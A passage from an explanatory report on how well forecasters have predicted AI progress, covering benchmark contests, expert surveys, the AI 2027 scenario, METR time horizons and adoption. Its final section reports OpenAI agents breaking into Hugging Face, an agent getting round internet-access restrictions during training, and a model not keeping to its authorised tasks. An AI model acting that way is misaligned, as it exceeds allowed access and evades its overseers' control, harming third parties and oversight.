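A weaker version of Hattiangadi's point holds. People who don't know how to build something have trouble saying when it will exist, and Häggström agrees. He likes a passage in which the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb imagines a Stone Age forecaster who has to predict the wheel. Anyone who could describe the wheel well enough to predict it would already be on the way to building one. Hattiangadi dismisses forecasts for this reason, but Häggström concludes only that we should be humble about them.

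Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, reaches a similar position from the sceptical side. He doubts that superintelligence will transform the world within a few years, but argues that the best objections concern the speed and scale of AI progress, not its direction. This is a good reason to prepare, but it is less useful to forecasters, who need to know the speed to give a date.

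Szilard's case shows what would make forecasting easier. He had the right mechanism in 1933 but didn't know which element would work, so he could not have predicted when a bomb would be built. By 1939 physicists had split uranium. They also had a threshold to measure against, because a chain reaction grows only if each fission causes more than one further fission on average. Enrico Fermi's team measured this average in piles of uranium and graphite too small to sustain a reaction, and used the results to calculate how large a working pile had to be. In December 1942 they built one that passed the threshold about when they expected.

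Researchers who study self-improving AI know the mechanism roughly as well as Szilard did in 1933, but they can't yet measure its strength as Fermi could. Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that would help most, including how fast algorithms are improving, how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. AI companies could measure all of these, and Cunningham and colleagues think the companies could publish them safely.

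## Have recent forecasts of AI been too fast or too slow?

Since 2021, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI test scores and company revenue would rise, while some executives and scenario writers have been too early in predicting when AI would match or replace people. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared the past 18 months with what various groups had expected. Superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly.

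| Forecast | Forecaster and date | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark in June 2022 | Professional forecasters, 2021 | 50.3% | Too slow |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | Superforecasters (2.3% chance) and experts (8.6%), 2022 | Happened in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI is smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Elon Musk, 2024 | Did not happen | Too fast |
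| AI solves a famous unsolved maths problem in about 2054 | Median of a survey of AI researchers, December 2024 | OpenAI claimed it in September 2026, unconfirmed | Probably too slow |
| 40% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2025 | Median of 421 volunteers, about a year ahead | 40.7% | Right |
| Revenue of $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together by the end of 2025 | The same volunteers | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
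| AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Sam Altman, January 2025 | Missed, by one public tally | Too fast |
| 85% on the SWE-bench Verified programming benchmark by mid-2025 | AI 2027, April 2025 | 74.5% | Too fast |
| Revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company in September 2026 | AI 2027, April 2025 | About $65 billion | Too slow |
| 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 94% by September 2026 | Too slow |

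### One day in June 2022

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest to forecast AI scores on four benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks that developers use to test AI systems. His group had created one of them, MATH, from problems in school mathematics competitions. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per benchmark by giving a range of likely scores for each June from 2022 to 2025.

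*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that AI improved faster on the MATH problems than forecasters had expected. When they made their forecasts, the best program got 6.9 per cent of the problems right. They expected 12.7 per cent by the end of June 2022 and a little over 50 per cent by 2025, which Steinhardt thought surprisingly high. Google published a score of 50.3 per cent on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast fell due. The record until then had been about 7 per cent, so if Google had waited until 1 July, the same forecast would have looked too optimistic.

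On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, the forecasters expected 57 per cent and the result was 68, also far outside their range. Programs improved somewhat faster than expected at understanding videos, and somewhat more slowly at recognising pictures altered to fool them. A more expensive forecast was no better. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the group gave only about a one in four chance that it would be above 50 per cent by then.

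Some forecasters did much better in the second year. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, found that he had slightly overestimated the MATH score, which rose to 69.6 per cent, and slightly underestimated MMLU. He had also predicted which improvements would produce the gains, and most of them happened, though he forgot that larger models usually train on more text. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU.

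A larger test began in 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning the Olympiad gold medal, for a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts gave it 8.6 per cent, for a score of 0.84. Both are far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50 per cent. The superforecasters had also given chances of only 9, 7 and 20 per cent to the scores that AI reached on three benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU. If the four results were independent, these forecasts would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. But the results were not independent, because better language models raised all the scores together, so the forecasts are closer to one large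 mistake than to four.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology in general. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended current trends, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly. The institute found no clear link between accuracy on these short-term questions and views on the risks by 2100. Accurately forecasting next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that someone's predicted date for a singularity is reliable.

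### Benchmarks that last eighteen months

Forecasters who expected AI to advance quickly have predicted benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, most of whom found it through social media and an AI newsletter. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. The survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with answers a computer can check, and on a test of machine-learning research. They were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a program can fix faults in real software.

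That last error may reflect flaws in the benchmark as much as mistakes by the forecasters. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit that found faulty tests in at least 82 of the 500 problems, including some tests that reject correct answers. Epoch AI had thought flawed questions were unlikely to explain why scores stalled near 80 per cent, but it was relying on lower estimates of the number of errors.

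Even this optimistic group expected AI companies to earn only about half of what they actually earned in 2025. It expected 2 per cent of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 per cent did.

Todd's forecasts were less successful, though he made them later. In August 2025 he predicted 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most members of his panel expected. AI reached 40 per cent within about four months. Todd gives two reasons for his mistake. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 per cent as tiny, when on a steady exponential it takes as long as a rise from 10 to 20. (This rule fails near the top, because no score can exceed 100 per cent.)

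AI systems now reach near-perfect scores on new benchmarks very quickly. FrontierMath's hardest section, Tier 4, opened in July 2025 with a best score of about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent. The two scores aren't perfectly comparable, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected errors in the section and cut it from 50 problems to 43. The ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, in March 2025. The best AI systems scored below 10 per cent at first and had nearly solved it within about a year and a half.

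The largest surprise came in research mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The figure for 2030 was 20 per cent (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. The result is still provisional, and he warns that mathematicians may need several years to confirm it.

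The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

### AI 2027 at two thirds of its speed

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027. It is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario makes many dated numerical predictions, so people can check it long before the end of 2027.

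AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts measurable progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The AI 2027 scenario predicted that the score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by the middle of 2025, but it rose only to 74.5 per cent, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI reached a valuation of $500 billion in October, whereas the scenario predicted that a company would be at that level in June. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

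The 65 per cent depends on how the project combines its results. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the project first averaged within each category. Without that step, the average pace is 75 per cent and the median is 84 per cent. One of the most important comparisons, the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, gives 104 per cent using the project's forecasting model, or 66 per cent using the graph it published, which contained an error.

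A slower pace delays later events more than earlier ones. The takeover of programming was forecast for the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the forecast pace, those 21 months become 32, which moves the takeover to late 2027. The 33 months to superintelligence become 51, which moves it to mid-2029. The project also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, and with that adjustment its range became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

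By mid-2026 the scenario looked more accurate. Todd cites a later estimate from the project that puts progress at 70 to 90 per cent of the predicted pace, and Anthropic was earning far more than the scenario had predicted for its leading company. He also points out that AI 2027 described the course of events its writers thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. Those dates moved later still during 2025, but Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of programming then moved from 2029 in early 2026 to 2028 by April.

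Some forecasts for 2025 failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tally, had settled five forecasts by September 2026 and counted four as misses. Three were due in 2025: Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce, and Anthropic head Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code. The fourth was Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. The ledger covers the "loudest" predictions, which probably lowers the success rate, and Altman had said only that agents might join the workforce.

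Amodei's forecast about AI-written code was wrong for the world as a whole, but only a little early for his own company. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) quotes Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming product, as saying in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic's official figure for May was lower, at over 80 per cent, and AI wrote a much smaller share of code elsewhere. Todd suggests that when a company leader says something will happen in six months, we should expect it in six to 18 months. This rule fits the past year and a half quite well, but nobody has tested it on anything as large as AGI.

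### The same researchers, asked differently

AI Impacts has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) repeated almost all the questions from the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so their answers are unusually easy to compare. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

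According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), researchers surveyed in 2016 gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the fourth, which AI Impacts published in September 2026. The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Most of the change came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, after ChatGPT was released.

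The researchers gave the latest date in December 2024, so it was already old when it was published. About 10 per cent of those invited replied, and AI Impacts used 1,580 of the responses. The survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, because it draws its names from conferences where those companies now publish less.

AI Impacts also asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the 50 per cent date was 2098, 56 years later than for every task. This makes little sense if an occupation is a collection of tasks, because a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. AI Impacts can't fully explain the gap. Researchers may have pictured software when asked about tasks, and robots doing jobs such as plumbing when asked about occupations.

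A smaller change in wording also affects forecasts. A survey can ask how likely machine intelligence is within 20 years, or how many years it will take for the chance to reach 50 per cent. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found that researchers asked for a number of years gave timelines 57 per cent shorter than those asked for a probability. If the probability answers implied a wait of 40 years, for example, the other answers would imply about 17.

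In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked about an easier target than the 2016 survey had used, machines that do more than 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the typical person paid to do them. Respondents forecast 2060, almost the same date as in 2016, although an easier target should come sooner. Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed 49 people from the 2016 survey, whose forecast had moved from 2062 to 2076, but that group was too small for a firm conclusion. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) warns against direct comparison with the 2019 survey because the definitions changed.

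The date a survey produces also depends on how analysts process the answers. Each researcher gives only three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Zhang and colleagues recalculated the 2016 result by their own method and got 2058 instead of 2061. Their curves also assume that machine intelligence is certain to arrive eventually, even if a respondent thinks it may never arrive.

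The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel uses a stricter definition of AGI. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as human labour. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the experts' median date as 2050 and the superforecasters' as 2047. These dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely. An expert who holds both median views therefore gives AGI a 40 per cent chance by 2050, rather than 50 per cent.

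Some researchers think AGI already exists if it is defined more loosely. In October 2026 the website Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AGI, defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22 per cent thought it already existed and another 44 per cent expected it within five years. Yet 52 per cent said it would take a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 per cent must have said this while also saying that AGI already existed or would within five years.

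Metaculus forecasts for AGI have recently moved later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) reports that the estimated wait had shrunk from 50 years to about five as of 2025, which put AGI around 2030. By late July 2026, the forecast date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. The wait had grown slightly, even though most benchmark forecasts in that period underestimated progress. One possible reason is that the question includes a robotics test, which language models can't pass just by getting better at mathematics. The paper also finds that different wordings of the same definition can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years, several times the recent shift in the date.

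Some forecasters still leave their terms undefined. The annual State of AI Report, by the investor Nathan Benaich, has graded 69 of its own year-ahead predictions since 2018, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Its latest list, from October 2026, ends with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this is the only prediction on the list without a definition. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also predicted AGI by 2027 in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong (that freely available models would fade) and four as open or too early to judge. In November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027.

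### From sixteen hours to a month

METR's time horizon has become the most common basis for such near dates. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and then gives the same tasks to an AI system. METR then fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human task time at which the curve predicts the system will succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the system can manage, and the system may finish them much faster than a person.

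A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50 per cent success rate and 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80 per cent. An employer who can't easily check the work would care more about the 80 per cent figure, and might want a success rate well above that.

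The horizon has to double about 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours to a working month, which is about 167 hours. A forecaster's estimate of how long that will take depends on which past years they use to measure the trend.

- METR's data since 2024 give a doubling time of 89 days, so the horizon reaches a month after about 10 months.
- The data since 2023 give 131 days, which makes it 15 months.
- The longer record, which starts in 2019, gives about 207 days and 23 months.

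These dates run from March 2027 to April 2028, counted from May 2026. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the three waits are about 20, 30 and 47 months. The recent data are more relevant but cover fewer models, and the fast pace since 2024 may partly come from training models to reason step by step. The longer record is less sensitive to any one improvement but includes years when the best models could barely program.

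Errors in the measured time horizon affect forecasts less than errors in its trend. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its recent estimates of the horizon by up to 20 per cent. At the fastest rate of growth, that would delay each forecast date by only about a month.

A more serious problem is that METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A forecaster who starts from 16 hours is therefore extrapolating from the limit of what METR can reliably measure, and METR can't yet tell whether the horizon is following the faster or the slower trend.

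The expert panel's forecasts of the 80 per cent horizon seem too slow on any of these trends. In a survey open from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the experts predicted a horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR published its figure of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030. Growing from 3.1 to eight hours takes about 1.4 doublings. Even at 207 days per doubling, that is about nine months, so the horizon would reach eight hours in early 2027. The 2030 forecast would be right only if progress slowed sharply.

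### Customers and pauses

A trend in test results doesn't show how soon people will use AI for real work. Observer describes sales of AI agents outside research and programming as lacklustre. OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to attract users to their web browsers with built-in agents, and a trial that let shoppers buy Walmart's goods through ChatGPT had disappointing results.

In August 2026 the consultancy McKinsey found that 40 per cent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The share of all American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. If that share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, it will reach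 50 per cent in a little under five years, or in less than three if it keeps growing by the same proportion every eight months.

Forecasters have been more accurate about the economy than about benchmarks. Todd reports that most people on the panel expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7 per cent. He and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and there hasn't been one.

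In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander separates when AI will be able to do people's jobs from when it will actually do them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will be intelligent enough for 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, and a 50 per cent chance by 2034. He also gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will be doing half of those jobs less than ten years after it reaches that level. He compares this with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far, but a system that could do somebody's job in 2034 might still not be doing it in 2044.

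Companies can also slow down on purpose, which can't be predicted by extending past trends. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models where tools were involved, and would resume training only when it was confident it had further safeguards. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

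If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, a complete pause of two weeks would leave it only about 10 per cent shorter than it would otherwise have been, while a six-month pause would leave it about a quarter as long. Work on other methods and at other companies would make up some of the difference.

Shelving a release affects the public record more than it affects what AI can do. As of October 2026, OpenAI had still not released the model that wrote its 722 mathematical papers. That model would count in a forecast about the best AI system in existence, even though outsiders could not test it, but not in a forecast about the best system on sale.
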